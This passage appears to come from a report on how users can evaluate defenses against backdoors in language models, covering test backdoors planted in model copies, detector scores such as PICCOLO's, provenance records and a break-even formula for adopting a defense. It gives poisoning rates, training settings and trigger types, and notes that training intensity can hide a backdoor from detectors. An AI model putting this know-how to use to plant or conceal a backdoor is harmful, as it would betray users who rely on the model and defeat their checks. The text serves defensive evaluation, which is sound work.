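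A password lock is almost a backdoor in reverse, because the unwanted behavior appears whenever the password is missing. The auditors therefore saw the low scores from the start and knew which tasks to train on, while someone checking for a backdoor has no such clue. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game did face opponents who were trying to mislead them, as users might too, but most tests of backdoor detectors don't include such opponents.

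### Planting a backdoor in a copy

Users can measure the attack success rate (ASR) for a backdoor they plant themselves. They copy the suspect model, choose a trigger, fine-tune the copy on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and check that the backdoor works. Then they apply the defense, with its settings already fixed, and measure the ASR again.

The unmodified suspect model can also stand in for the missing clean model, at least for the planted backdoor. Its rate of target answers on the same triggered texts is the floor for the comparison, unless the user happens to have picked the attacker's own trigger.

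If the defense fails this test, the user knows it doesn't work against at least one simple attack on this model. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real attacker may have done something different. In Yan and colleagues' tests, changing only the training intensity could hide a backdoor from a detector.

Their settings suggest a range to try. For ordinary training, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once ASR reached 70%. For light training, they poisoned 0.5% and halved the learning rate. For heavy training, they multiplied the ordinary learning rate by five and continued for 200 passes through the data. A user could make 12 copies, one for each combination of these three intensities with a rare-word, sentence, syntax or style trigger.

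Suppose the defense stops all 12 backdoors that the user tests. If those 12 were a random sample of possible backdoors, the share that gets past the defense could be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence. But they are not a random sample, and an attacker can look for backdoors the user left out. Chat models also need tests with different target outputs, since a defense can stop backdoors that force refusals but miss those that produce harmful answers.

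### Borrowing scores and checking origins

A published detection rate can help a user estimate the chance that a model has a backdoor. Suppose that chance starts at 1% and the user runs PICCOLO. In Yan and colleagues' test on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers, PICCOLO flagged 81% of backdoored models and 4% of clean ones. At those rates, an alarm raises the chance to about 17%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.2%.

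But if PICCOLO always misses the attacker's kind of backdoor, as it nearly always did on SST-2, the chance of a backdoor stays at about 1% even when there is no alarm. Scores are even less useful across different kinds of data. Reese and colleagues found that detection methods which work for images often fail for language, and that adapting them took TrojAI's teams a lot of work.

Provenance records, which document where a model came from, can lower the initial 1%. A checksum can confirm that the file matches the publisher's release, and a signature can confirm who released it. Neither shows that the publisher trained the model honestly or had clean data. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks alongside careful data sourcing, input filtering and continuous monitoring, but they consider it impractical for any one organization to fully vet all the outside data and models it uses.

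A stronger record would prove that the provider ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues discussed this approach in 2022 and noted that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can hide a backdoor in them. The user could supply those numbers. This approach suits a user who only rents computing power, but it is much harder when the provider also designs the training, and it can't be applied afterwards to a downloaded model.

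### Deciding without the missing number

Users can also turn the break-even calculation around and ask how much a defense would have to achieve to be worth its cost. With q as the chance of a backdoor, p as the share of triggered inputs if there is one, and H and h as the harms of an attack and an ordinary error, the smallest worthwhile drop in ASR when triggers are rare is approximately:

needed ΔASR = ΔCACC · h / (q · p · H)

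Suppose a defense lowers clean accuracy by one point, p is 1 in 100,000, and a successful attack does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the model certainly has a backdoor (q = 1), the defense must lower ASR by at least 20 points. If q is only 1%, it would have to lower ASR by 2,000 points, which is impossible, so the user should leave the defense off however good its published scores are. With q still at 1%, the requirement returns to 20 points if an attack does 500,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

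Users can more easily judge whether a defense is likely to lower the attack success rate (ASR) by 20 points than estimate the exact ASR. ONION has lowered ASR by that much against rare-word triggers in several independent tests, so it is a reasonable choice for users mainly concerned about those triggers, but a poor one against syntax triggers.
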